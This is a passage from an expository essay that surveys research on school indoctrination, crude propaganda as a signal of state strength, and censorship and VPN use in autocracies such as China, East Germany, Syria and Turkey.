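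*Political indoctrination at school has a lasting impact on children's future prospects* (Nicińska, 2024) reports results for about 200,000 people in the 2002 census. Each additional year of school after the reform raised the chance of finishing secondary school by 1.15 percentage points, of finishing university by 1.42 points, and of being in the labour force about fifty years later by 1.69 points. In a separate survey, people who had experienced less indoctrination were more likely to hold themselves responsible for how their lives had gone and less likely to hold the authorities responsible. But they were about as likely as others to have left-wing views.

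If these estimates are right, the lessons made people more passive without making them more socialist. A ruler might settle for passive citizens, but in this case the workforce also became less educated. One reason for caution is that most of the affected pupils were born during the war or just after it, while the comparison group was born in the years that followed. Being born in winter may have mattered more under German occupation than in peacetime.

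Poland's next big school reform, after communism fell in 1989, made no measurable difference to education or employment. In an earlier version of the study, *Long-Lasting Effects of Communist Indoctrination in School* (2020), Costa-Font, García-Hombrados and Nicińska attribute this to how little indoctrination was left to remove. Many teachers had joined or supported the opposition movement Solidarity, and neither they nor the pupils and parents took the remaining ideology classes seriously.

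East German schools seem to have had more success. Elsayed, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) used a survey of about 5,000 East Germans from 1989 and 1990, just before reunification. People born in 1971 or earlier had typically finished twelve years of East German schooling when the Berlin Wall fell, and younger people had about one year less for each year after 1971 they were born. The researchers found that the relationship between age and opinion changed at the same point. More schooling reduced support for capitalism and for reunification with the West, by as much as 6.7 percentage points a year on one measure. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the survey included few people born close to the 1971 cut-off.

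More than two decades later, the effect remained among men but not among women. Men with more East German schooling were less satisfied with the market economy, less likely to call the old regime a dictatorship and more likely to support the radical-right party Alternative für Deutschland. Since men and women had given similar answers in 1989 and 1990, something later in their lives must have caused the difference. Elsayed and colleagues suspect that women adapted faster to the new system, but their evidence is weak.

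### Why lessons might work better than broadcasts

No study has given similar people the same message through both school and radio, so the argument that school has more effect rests on comparing very different outcomes. There are several reasons to expect lessons to have more effect than broadcasts, some better tested than others.

The simplest explanation is that schooling lasts longer. Hitler's radio campaign of 1933 lasted five weeks, while a Chinese student used the politics textbooks for three years. The evidence from Poland and East Germany supports this explanation, since each extra year at school had a measurable effect. So does *Children of the State*, which uses reforms to compulsory schooling in 15 European countries and finds that ideological education increased support for autocratic leadership. The evidence from Nazi Germany is less clear, because Voigtländer and Voth's main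 comparison puts children born in 1930, who could have had about nine years of Nazi schooling, in the same group as those born in 1939, who had hardly started school when the war ended.

Children may also be easier to persuade than adults. Germans born before 1920 lived through the same twelve years of Nazi broadcasts, mostly as adults, and were less antisemitic in the later surveys than people who had been children at the time. But most of the older group had left school before the Nazis took over, so the difference could be due to their age or to the lessons they missed.

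A third possibility is that pupils rarely hear anyone contradict the textbook. Cantoni and colleagues could check this because some of their students followed foreign media. Those students had different political opinions from the rest, but the new textbooks changed their views about as much. This counts against the idea that schools need a monopoly on information to change pupils' views, at least when the lessons concern something as abstract as trust in officials. Contradiction from people children know may matter more. In *Taught to hate* (2015), Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who thought his generation had no chance unless their parents resisted, and few parents did.

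Finally, exams reward the official answer. Chinese science students also had to take a politics test, but it counted for much less in university admissions than the humanities students' test. The new books changed the two groups' opinions by similar amounts, except that the effect on science students' views of markets was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. High-stakes exams therefore do not seem to be essential for changing students' opinions, although every student in the study faced some kind of test.

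Pressure to give the right answer can also produce pupils who merely recite it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin's Degradation of Education Increases Cynicism Among Young Russians* cites a 2025 study that found more self-censorship and mechanical compliance in Russian schools as the government tightened its control of lessons. These findings describe how people behave at school, and pupils who comply mechanically may believe all, some or none of what they repeat.

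### Attitudes and loyalty

People can keep an opinion that a government taught them without supporting that government. The Germans who told interviewers in 1996 that Jews had too much influence had lived in a democracy for decades, and their answers don't show that they wanted the Nazis back. In East Germany, schooling made young people more favourable to a "reformed" socialism, but they could favour that and still want the existing rulers gone.

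East Germany also tried to teach loyalty directly. The Loop's *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats* estimates that conscripts received between 600 and 1,000 hours of political education in 18 months of service. It used more than 370,000 personnel files to test whether this education made people more committed officials, and concluded that it did not.

A government's treatment of young people may affect their politics more than what it teaches them. After the 1973 coup in Chile, Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship steadily cut the number of university places. *Dictatorship, Higher Education and Social Mobility* finds that counties where enrolment fell furthest voted more strongly against him in the 1988 plebiscite that led to the return of democracy.

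Taiwan is a counterexample. *Education, Indoctrination, and Mass Mobilization in Autocracies* (Tetteh and Edgell, 2024) cites research in which people who spent longer under the old nationalist curriculum were more likely to support the Kuomintang, the party that had imposed it.

The evidence that lessons prevent protest is weaker. In a separate survey of educated Chinese adults, people whose trust in local officials was one standard deviation higher were 2 percentage points less likely to have joined a demonstration in the past three years. From this, Cantoni and colleagues calculate that the new textbooks might make students 15 to 20 percent less likely to take part in disruptive protest. The calculation assumes that trust itself reduces protest, but people who trust officials may protest less because they have fewer grievances.

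Tetteh and Edgell studied 97 countries between 1950 and 2019, using experts' ratings of how tightly each autocracy controlled what schools taught and of how much people demonstrated. Where control was tighter, people demonstrated less for democracy and more for autocracy. However, *Does Education Indoctrinate?* (2018), which uses surveys of over 300,000 people in 96 countries, finds that more educated people had more emancipated political values even in autocracies, though the difference was smaller there than in democracies.

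The protest figures are correlations, and a government that watches teachers closely probably watches demonstrators closely too. Tetteh and Edgell controlled for repression, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether people stayed at home out of belief, fear or doubt that others would protest.

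## Propaganda as a show of strength

A government does not need people to believe its propaganda if fear alone keeps them from protesting. That may explain why some governments put out messages so crude that hardly anyone could believe them.

Official propaganda in Syria praised Hafiz al-Asad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000, as a "gallant knight" and the country's "premier pharmacist". In *Acting "As If"* (1998), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen retells a story she heard in Syria about an officer who ordered his soldiers to describe their dreams of the night before. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed a ladder of fire to kiss it. Another said he had seen the leader crush the sun in his hands and light up the earth with his own face. Probably no one in the regiment believed these were real dreams. Yet the government spent scarce money for decades on getting people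 to say such things.

Wedeen (2000), in *Ambiguities after Asad*, argues that the purpose of the propaganda about Asad was obedience. Syrians had to act "as if" they revered him, and whenever they hung his picture in a shop window or held up placards that formed his face, they showed each other that the government could make most people obey most of the time. Absurdity helped, because a shopkeeper who displays a portrait of a man he despises reveals more about that man's power than a shopkeeper who admires him. A review in *Middle East Quarterly* quotes Wedeen's book as saying that the regime could make people "say the ridiculous" and "avow the absurd".

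Syrians also joked about the cult, and the authorities let some critical comedies and cartoons circulate. Jokes let people discover that others did not believe either, which should have made resistance easier. But Wedeen thinks they also strengthened the cult, since everyone who laughed was admitting that they obeyed against their will. Her argument is perceptive, but it makes her theory hard to test, because the theory would fit both solemn crowds and mocking ones.

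The idea also applies to ancient propaganda. A 2015 post on the blog *Abandoned Footnotes* describes the historian Paul Veyne's argument about Trajan's Column in Rome, which has 184 scenes of the emperor's wars carved in a spiral. People on the ground can make out only the lowest two turns. Veyne concluded that the column impressed Romans by its size and excess, whatever the carvings showed.

### Why a weak government might not copy a strong one

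Citizens usually cannot tell how well their government would cope with an uprising. They cannot learn this from its boasts alone, because a weak government also has reason to boast. Huang (2015), in *Propaganda as Signaling*, proposes that propaganda can still be informative, because imposing it on a whole society takes strength.

The logic is easiest to see in a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose that scaring people out of protesting is worth 10 to any government. Filling every channel with flattery costs a strong government 6 and a weak one 15. The strong government gains 4 from doing it, while the weak one would lose 5 and so doesn't try. Citizens who see the flattery can correctly infer that the government is strong, and citizens who don't see it can infer that it is weak. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types of government behave differently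 and neither would gain by switching. It requires that

**c_S < B < c_W**

where B is the value of deterring protest and c_S and c_W are what the display costs a strong and a weak government.

The main reasons crude propaganda is harder for weak governments than for strong ones are probably not financial. A strong government can order every station to carry the same programme, as China's does with its stodgy seven o'clock evening news, while a weak one would have to bargain with editors. Crude propaganda also annoys people, which is more dangerous for a weak government because they might be able to overthrow it.

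Huang tested the theory on students at a Chinese university, who had to take courses in political education. Only 8 percent said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Huang measured each student's exposure by how much of the content they could recall. Students who recalled more were no more satisfied with China's system of government, but they were more likely to think the government was good at keeping control and less willing to take part in dissent.

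One objection is that good students may judge the government's strength more accurately, whatever they learned in class. Someone signing as "HF", presumably Huang, replied under the blog post that he had compared students with similar academic records, so the remaining differences in recall should reflect how much attention they happened to pay. That weakens the objection but doesn't rule out differences in temperament. A cautious student might memorise what the Party wants him to know and also stay away from protests.

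Unlike these courses, the new high-school textbooks raised students' trust in officials. The two results are compatible because the textbook researchers compared students who had read different books, while Huang compared more and less attentive students who had taken the same courses.

### One message with two effects

A later experiment gives better evidence, because Huang decided at random who saw the propaganda. For *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), he recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-sourcing website in April 2016 and sent them to an anonymous survey on an American one. Hard propaganda is his term for crude, heavy-handed messages that few people find convincing but that display the state's power. He used three real examples, all recent:

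- a gushing poem about Xi Jinping's tour of state media offices, with a photograph of a slogan declaring that the state broadcaster's surname was "Party";
- an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party, in language reminiscent of the Cultural Revolution;
- a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers were satisfied with that year's televised New Year gala, which Chinese viewers had widely ridiculed.

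A quarter of the participants read each message and the rest read none. Huang then asked the participants what they thought of the country and the government, and whether they would join a "collective walk", a familiar code word for a protest.

The propaganda worsened people's opinions of their country and made them less willing to protest. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who had read any of the messages scored 0.07 lower on willingness to protest and 0.05 higher on interest in moving abroad. An index summing five attitudes fell by 0.19, a little under 0.04 per question. The poem had the largest effect on opinions, lowering ratings of China's situation and of the government's responsiveness by almost 0.09 each. The gala report, the blandest of the three, had no reliable effect on opinions, but it reduced willingness to protest by about as much as the poem did.

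It may seem odd that people would like a government less and also become less likely to oppose it. But whether to protest depends on the odds as well as on the grievance. In a simple model, a person joins if

**p × G > (1 − p) × C**

where p is the chance that the protest succeeds, G is how much she would gain from success, and C is the punishment if it fails. Suppose that G is 10, C is 5 and she puts the chance of success at 40 percent. The left side is 4 and the right side is 3, so she joins. Now she reads a fawning poem about the leader. It disgusts her, and G rises to 12. It also reminds her that the government can print such things without anyone objecting, and she lowers p to 25 percent. The left side is now 3 and the right side is 3.75, so she stays at home, angrier than before.

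If the government later stumbles and p returns to 40 percent, she has more reason to protest than she did at the start. Huang calls this the pathology of hard propaganda. It deters people now but raises the risk of unrest later, when the state is no longer as strong as its slogans claim. He suggests that governments accept this tradeoff when they need quick results, for example when the economy is slowing. He also offers a less calculated reason, that officials find wooden propaganda easier to write than the persuasive kind.

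The effects are small and imprecise. The margin of error puts the drop in willingness to protest between about 0.01 and 0.12. Participants might also have become more nervous about admitting they would protest, although nervous people would probably not have become more critical of their country at the same time. A bigger gap is that Huang does not report how strong people thought the state was. He infers from the drop in willingness to protest that the propaganda signaled strength. But the readers who became keener to move abroad might have given up on China, which would also make protest seem pointless.

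### Television that people enjoy

Governments, including China's, increasingly pay for soap operas, films and viral videos. This is called soft propaganda because it carries its message in entertainment, news or national feeling, and it is meant to be believed. For *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 people in China real clips from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts. Each clip had a nationalist theme, usually a foreign violation of China's sovereignty, and had already drawn hundreds of thousands or millions of views.

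The clips made people angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility was still measurable five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. But the clips didn't change how people rated their own government's performance, or how willing they were to protest against it.

These results are nearly the reverse of Huang's. His crude messages lowered opinions of the regime and deterred protest, while the polished ones changed opinions about foreigners but did not affect protest. The comparison is loose because the two studies' messages differed in topic as well as style, and nobody has compared crude and polished versions of the same nationalist message here. But the results still fit the pattern in the broadcasting studies, where people seemed easiest to persuade about things they could not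 check.

Soft propaganda can also change views on domestic policy. Pan, Shao and Xu (2020), in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, made videos that imitated Chinese state news and found that viewers were more supportive of the promoted policies for up to 48 hours. However, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, conclude that mixing propaganda with entertainment leads audiences to disengage. They examined seven million posts by 96 state media accounts and found a sharp rise in this kind of propaganda.

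### Eight million newspaper articles

If only strong governments can risk absurd propaganda, it should be common where rulers face no real opposition and rare elsewhere. Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter checked this for their book *Propaganda in Autocracies* (2023), using over eight million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries. They measured how positive or negative the words were around each mention of the government.

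The Carters propose that an autocrat's propaganda depends on whether elections constrain him. Some autocrats hold elections that they could lose, or at least could not rig without some popular support. Their newspapers need a reputation for honesty, so they report some failures and bad news. In *The Politics of Pro-regime Propaganda*, a chapter of the book, the Carters find that these papers cover the government much as Fox News covers Republicans. Where elections don't constrain the ruler at all, coverage is about four times as flattering. Newspapers there pretend that the opposition does not exist, tell readers that the world envies their country, and threaten readers with violence.

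Huang (2024), reviewing the book, accepts the correlation but doubts that elections are the cause. He points to Gabon in the 1990s, one of the Carters' own cases. Student protests, strikes and pressure from France forced President Omar Bongo to accept term limits and independent newspapers, and the state media softened too. The concessions and the softer state media may both have resulted from Bongo's loss of power over the rest of society. This seems right, and signalling theory would predict it, since a ruler who has lost control of the streets can no longer sustain the display of strength.

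The Carters also ran a list experiment in China. According to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, they found no evidence that propaganda had persuaded people, but they did find that exposure to it could frighten people and so make them less inclined to protest. Because list experiments are imprecise, the null result on persuasion is weaker evidence than the effect on protest.

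#### From praise to threats

The evidence so far that propaganda deters protest comes from what people told researchers they would do. In another chapter, *Propaganda and Protest*, the Carters look at actual protests. Across the countries they studied, a spike in praise for the government went with 10 percent lower odds of a protest the next day, and the effect halved every two to five days. Their earlier article, *Propaganda and Protest in Autocracies* (2021), covered 30 countries and found a 15 percent reduction that faded half as fast. Either way, a government would have to keep up the praise to keep the benefit.

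These figures are hard to interpret because a government that expects trouble may print more praise and also send out more police. The Carters got around part of this problem for China. Newspapers there use "stability" and "harmony" as codewords for repression, and *Workers' Daily*, a national paper, prints them more often around the anniversaries of separatist unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang. People in distant provinces read the same paper but mostly don't know the dates. The Carters confirmed this with a survey, dropped nine provinces where the dates might matter, and found that police elsewhere were no more likely to break up protests on those days. So if protests in the remaining provinces fell, the threatening language was a plausible reason.

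They estimate that doubling the mentions of these words halved the number of protests over the following week. After a day with 8.5 mentions of "stability", which is typical, their model predicts about 20 protests in the next week. After a day with 16 mentions, it predicts about 10.

That is a very large effect for eight extra words in a newspaper, and Huang notes that few people read this one. Its social media posts often get no comments. The Carters reply in effect that state outlets coordinate their messages, so the newspaper's content indicates what people were hearing everywhere. If so, the estimate measures the effect of a nationwide increase in threats of unknown size. Most Han Chinese also have little sympathy for separatists, as Huang points out about a related claim in the book, and may find talk of stability in Xinjiang reassuring. The direction of the effect is credible, but the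 estimate of its size should not be taken literally.

A related claim is that the government shows its repression of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang, to the Han majority as a warning. The Carters develop it in *Broadcasting Out-Group Repression to the In-Group* (2024), using a million articles from six newspapers. Huang is unconvinced by the version in the book, because the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, covered Xinjiang more than usual around the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre in only half of the years after the 2009 violence in the region.

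### Turkey before and during an election

Researchers can study open opponents of the government more easily in Turkey than in China, which has few. Turkey has millions because President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who controls most of the media, still faces elections he could lose. *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda* (Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments there with government videos designed to project power. One video celebrated the nation's resistance to its enemies from Gallipoli to the failed coup of 2016. The comparison group watched slides of nature.

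The researchers ran the experiment with 2,312 people in late 2022, when politics was quiet, and again with 3,974 people in the last weeks before the May 2023 election. Both times, the videos gave Erdoğan's supporters a stronger sense of belonging to society. His opponents became angrier and more anxious, though their sense of belonging also rose, probably because some of them liked the patriotic imagery. The videos also made core supporters more willing to join pro-government rallies, especially during the campaign.

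In 2022 the video lowered opponents' stated willingness to join an anti-government protest by six to seven percentage points. Relative to how much people's answers varied, this effect was close to the one Huang found in China. During the 2023 campaign the videos had roughly zero effect on this willingness, although they upset opponents at least as much as before.

One explanation is that opponents could now see crowds on their own side, so they no longer learned much about their chances from a video about the government's strength. Another is that they had already seen so many similar videos during the campaign that one more made no difference. The sample may also have changed, if frightened opponents avoided political surveys at such a tense time. The researchers favour the first explanation, but two surveys are not enough to show which is right.

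The 2023 result makes fear of the survey itself a less likely explanation for the 2022 result. In 2022, half of the opponents who saw the video thought the government was behind the survey, compared with 16 percent of those who saw the slides, so the video viewers had more reason to hide their plans. But in 2023 the share who suspected the government was even higher, at 61 percent, and the deterrent effect still disappeared.

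It is less clear what deterred people from protesting in 2022. Anxiety should discourage protest, but the researchers found no consistent sign that it made opponents less willing to take part. They did find signs that anger made opponents more willing, as expected. People may instead have calmly reassessed the odds, as in Huang's theory.

#### When the government changes its mind

Yang and Zhu found a similar weakness in China. In December 2022, weeks after rare nationwide protests, the government abruptly abandoned its strict COVID restrictions. The researchers showed 3,314 people real news reports on the policy and asked whether they would protest against a seven-day local lockdown. A stern report ordering the country to reopen did not reliably deter them, but it made them more likely to think that the state would regard such a protest as rightful, since local officials who imposed a lockdown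 would now be defying Beijing.

People who read an equally stern report of Xi demanding unwavering commitment to the old policy, and then the order to reopen, became less willing to protest. Yang and Zhu suggest that a government able to reverse itself so brazenly looks even stronger, but the difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance. Contradiction clearly did not help the softer messages, since people who read scientific arguments first for the restrictions and then against them thought worse of the government's record on COVID.

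### Cost and force

In the invented example, flattery on every channel imposed a burden of 15 on a weak government and 6 on a strong one, against a benefit of 10. If something cut those burdens to 4 and 2, both governments would broadcast the flattery, and citizens could no longer use it to tell them apart. A display is informative only while copying it would be too great a burden for a weak government. That burden can be money, the effort of making thousands of shopkeepers hang up a portrait, or the risk of angering people who might rebel.

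A threat can also work because people expect the government to carry it out. Patane (2019), in *Regime Rhetoric and Protests*, used monthly records of events to compare what governments said about protests with what they did to protesters. Hostile statements alone and repression alone were each associated with more protest, but the two together were associated with less. Governments tend to speak out and crack down when unrest is already growing, which could explain the increases but makes the decrease when they did both more striking.

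The American evidence fits this condition, though not neatly. In *Does Hard Propaganda (Also) Work in Democracies?*, Lutscher and Donnay tested images that the Trump administration used during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Lutscher and colleagues report that the coercive images made the administration's opponents more willing to protest. This could be because a president who has to respect the right to protest can threaten less credibly than a dictator. It could also be because many people were already demonstrating, as many were attending opposition rallies in Turkey in 2023.

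In Syria, Asad's cult spread from the ruling party into ordinary people's lives after his army crushed the Muslim Brotherhood at Hama in 1982, and Wedeen lists the credible threat of punishment among the reasons it worked. In China, the *People's Daily* warned on 26 April 1989 that there would be "no peace" unless students left Tiananmen Square, and tens of thousands more people joined them the next day. The army cleared the square that June, killing many protesters. One of the codewords that the Carters later counted as threats came from Deng Xiaoping's slogan of that period, "Stability overrides everything".

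## Censorship, distraction and access to outside information

Censorship can keep people from finding a reason to protest or from finding each other, while threats deter people who already have a reason. In *Censored* (2018), as Talgatova recounts, the political scientist Margaret Roberts divides the methods of censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for writing or sharing the wrong thing. Friction means making information slow, expensive or awkward to reach, and flooding means burying it under other material. Deleting a post counts as friction, though a strong form of it, because a determined reader may still find a copy.

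### What Chinese censors delete

China's government and its social media companies employ people to read posts and remove them by hand. To learn what these censors were looking for, King, Pan and Roberts downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 services before anyone could delete them, then checked which ones disappeared (*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, 2013). In a talk about the study, King and colleagues estimated that the government employed about 200,000 censors and that a single large company such as Sina employed up to 1,000 more. AI could do much of the reading that these censors do.

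Chinese censors left much harsh criticism alone. They concentrated on posts about events that might bring crowds onto the streets, and deleted these whether the writer supported the government or attacked it. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting past censorship, they deleted about 80 percent of posts about such events, compared with about 10 percent of other posts. For example, after the authorities arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts about him surged and so did deletions, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

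*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017), a later study by the same researchers, offers an explanation. Online complaints help the central government identify failing local officials. People under unelected rulers already have plenty of grievances, so one more is of little use to someone trying to start an uprising. News that a crowd is gathering is far more dangerous, because it changes what people expect their neighbours to do.

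Talgatova cites later studies, from China and elsewhere, in which censors also removed criticism that did not call for action. One found that Chinese censors tolerated complaints about the government's performance more than challenges to the Party's right to rule. The 2013 result therefore describes what censors prioritized, and critics could not assume that avoiding calls for action would protect them. Private companies add to the uncertainty. In Russia, media firms disproportionately rejected advertisements with anti-government messages even when no official had told them to.

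### Small obstacles

The Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China, works largely by making those sites inconvenient to reach. Around 2016 it blocked nine of the world's 20 most visited news sites, according to *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018). People could still read them through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer abroad. Some VPNs were free, others cost up to 25 dollars a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use in 2015. Yet only about 3 to 5 percent of people regularly used one, according to estimates.

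The government could have closed more of these gaps. It cut off some cheaper VPNs during the annual session of the People's Congress but let most of them operate for the rest of the year, presumably because businesses needed them.

Roberts argues that such gaps do the government little harm. Most people are impatient and have other things to read, so a small inconvenience puts them off, especially if they don't notice it. They may blame a slow page on a bad connection, whereas after an arrest everyone knows there was something to hide. The few people who badly want the information can still get it with some effort, which gives them less reason to be angry.

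### Flooding

Many people in China suspected the government of hiring commenters to argue for it online. They called these commenters the "50-cent party", after the supposed fee per post. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. King and colleagues then extracted 43,757 posts that commenters had reported to the office as completed work.

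Government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus, had written more than 99 percent of the posts, and the emails contained no evidence that anyone earned 50 cents a post. The posts also contained almost no argument. In a random sample of 200, none taunted foreign countries or challenged the government's critics. About 80 percent of the full set was what the researchers call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and thanks to revolutionary martyrs.

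To see whether other places did the same, the researchers looked in 100 more counties for accounts that had ten or fewer followers and interacted with the county government's page. Cheerleading made up 64 percent of these accounts' posts, and argument or taunting about 8 percent. The researchers then posed as ordinary citizens and asked the account holders, in flattering terms, whether they had experience guiding public opinion. Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of known government commenters and 19 percent of other users. Only 6.5 percent replied, but the match between the first two figures is good evidence that the method found government commenters.

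King and colleagues estimate that the government fabricated 448 million posts a year. This is much less certain than their findings on content because they scaled it up from one district, Zhanggong. The emails covered about 30,200 posts in a year and included 202 of the 1,031 dedicated commenting accounts that the researchers could identify there, so they multiplied by about five to get 154,000 posts, or 0.53 per internet user. They applied this rate to about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi province, but used a figure of 14.7 million for the province when they scaled the result up to the whole country. Applying the district's rate directly to China's 618 million internet users gives 328 million posts.

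They also say that one in every 178 posts on commercial sites was fabricated, but that figure seems to include fabricated posts on government sites. By their own figures, commercial sites carried about 80 billion posts, of which 212 million were fabricated, or roughly one in 380.

The researchers conclude that the posts were meant to distract people from events that could lead to protest. The best evidence is an email exchange about riots in Xinjiang in 2013. At 5:30 p.m. the Zhanggong office circulated a message describing the riots as terrorism. By 8 p.m. it had reported to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts about subjects such as local economic development.

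Most of the other bursts of posts are weaker evidence. Only two of the eight largest followed unrest. The biggest, of more than 18,000 posts, praised martyrs around Tomb Sweeping Day, when Chinese people honour the dead. The government does worry about protests on that day, but a propaganda office that was not trying to distract anyone might have written the same posts. King and colleagues did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone. The posts were unlikely to work as signalling, though, because readers did not know that the government had written them.

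### Free access for students in Beijing

If friction is the main thing keeping people from foreign news, they should read some once it is removed. Chen and Yang tested this with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, starting in November 2015. They set aside 331 students who already used a VPN and gave a random two-thirds of the others 18 months of free access to a fast VPN that was normally expensive. The service logged which foreign sites the students visited.

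Only 55 percent of the students given just the VPN activated it. Laziness doesn't explain the low rate, since 86 percent of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Students who actively used the VPN spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, over half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter and almost none on foreign news.

Chen and Yang also encouraged a random two-thirds of the students with free VPNs to read the news. For two months they sent these students newsletters that described blocked news sites and explained how foreign coverage differed from China's. The newsletters had little effect on what the students read. For the next two months the researchers offered four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Among students who had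 activated the VPN, reading time on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week.

The quizzes ended in March 2016, but the students kept reading for the remaining year of the experiment. When news broke of the Panama Papers, leaked files about the offshore wealth of politicians and their families, they spent more than twice their usual time on the site. At the end, 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to keep the VPN.

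#### How reading the news changed them

By April 2017 the encouraged students differed from the others in what they knew, what they thought and what they planned:

- They answered 0.9 more questions correctly on a seven-question quiz about censored news, but did no better on news that Chinese media had covered.
- They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 percent that year, while the other students expected about 6.8 percent.
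- Their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale.
- The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher, compared with 21 percent among the other students.

They were no more likely to report having protested. The news seems to have made them want to leave China more than to change it.

The median persuasion rate across outcomes was 45 percent, far higher than the 8 percent for China's new textbooks. These students were learning of events that other sources had kept from them, while students with new textbooks were reading a revised version of a familiar story, so the gap doesn't show that foreign journalists are more persuasive than textbook writers. The news also didn't make every belief more accurate, as the encouraged students became too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market and too optimistic about American growth.

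The students may have given the answers the researchers seemed to want. To check, Chen and Yang sent the same newsletters and quizzes to some students without a VPN, and their views barely changed. The participants were also elite students with unusual interests and prospects, so the effects may differ in size for other Chinese people.

#### Why they had not looked before

Fear probably doesn't explain the lack of interest, since $2.50 would be a small payment for taking a serious political risk. The quiz may have given students an innocent excuse to visit the site, but they kept visiting after that excuse expired in March 2016. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. After reading it, the students rated it as more valuable and trusted it more. Habit could also explain some of the continued reading, and the experiment cannot fully separate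 the two explanations.

Word of mouth did not make up for the lack of interest. If a student learned of a censored event from foreign news, each roommate's chance of knowing about it rose by only about 12 percentage points. Chen and Yang used these results to simulate giving every student free access, and estimated that the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers would rise by just 3 percentage points. If every student also received the encouragement, that share would reach 98 percent.

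The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, which is unlikely. But it shows why an imperfect firewall can be enough. As long as few people think foreign news is worth the trouble of getting around it, the government does not have to pay for a perfect barrier or cut businesses off from the world.

### West German television

East Germany tolerated a much larger gap in its censorship. Most of its people could watch West German television, and many scholars later assumed that this had undermined communism. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) tested that assumption with a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell.

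Hills and distance blocked the signal in most of the Dresden district. There, 64 percent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in the seven other districts surveyed. In its simplest form, Kern and Hainmueller's estimate of the effect of watching is

**(S_other − S_Dresden) / (W_other − W_Dresden)**

where S is average support for the regime and W is the share who watched. Like the persuasion rate, it divides a difference between places by the difference in exposure. It gives the effect on people who watched if they had a signal and did not if they had none.

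Watching made these people more supportive of the regime, by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. A direct comparison of viewers with non-viewers showed no clear difference in support, probably because people who disliked the regime were more eager to watch. Regional figures on applications to leave the country also fit the finding that television increased support.

The likely reason is that East Germans watched mainly for fun. On a five-point scale, viewers were 0.4 points more satisfied with what they could do in their free time. They also felt slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because they had seen reports about its unemployment and crime, but that difference could be due to chance.

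The study's main weakness is that nearly all the people without Western television lived in one district, Dresden. Dresden resembled the other districts in consumer spending, housing and many other respects, and had voted much like them in 1946. But a local grievance that none of these measures captured would look just like an effect of television. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that Western broadcasts were steadily turning young East Germans against their government. *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, by Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, reports no evidence that the broadcasts played an important part in mobilising the 1989 protests either.

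### A door-to-door campaign in Turkey

People don't have to look for information that is brought to their homes, but they may still draw different conclusions from it. The American Economic Association's *More information, more polarization* (2022) describes an experiment that the economist Ceren Baysan ran before Turkey's 2017 referendum on giving the president more power. Canvassers visited some neighbourhoods and explained that the change would weaken political accountability.

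On average the visits made no difference to the vote. But the "no" vote rose by 0.8 percentage points in the quarter of neighbourhoods where the opposition had been strongest, and fell by 0.6 points in the quarter where the opposition had been weakest. These shifts are small, but they were measured in actual votes, so fear of an interviewer can't explain them.

Many supporters of the reform thought Turkey needed a stronger president for its security after the failed coup of 2016. Hearing that the president would gain power may have given them another reason to vote for the reform. In Beijing, by contrast, students who had thought well of the government changed their views more than other students did. They spent many months reading about events they had never heard of, while the Turkish voters heard a short argument about a question the country was already debating.

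### When censorship makes people look

Low demand for outside information protects a government, but the government can accidentally raise that demand. On 29 September 2014, three days after mass protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, whose study Chen and Yang cite, found that the block led many Chinese people to visit other blocked websites for the first time.

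The block cut the number of people posting to Instagram from mainland China with a location tag by almost half. The rest found a way around it. VPN Express rose in a day from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. Users of one discussion forum were posting several new VPN tutorials a minute, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

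These people could have downloaded a VPN at any time, as the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom, points out, but they did so only when they lost something they used every day. The VPN that restored their access to Instagram also gave them access to every other blocked site. The number of people joining Twitter from mainland China jumped more than sixfold that day. Most of the accounts they followed belonged to entertainers and athletes, but by their second day the newcomers mentioned Hong Kong's politics about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also surged, including those about the Tiananmen massacre.

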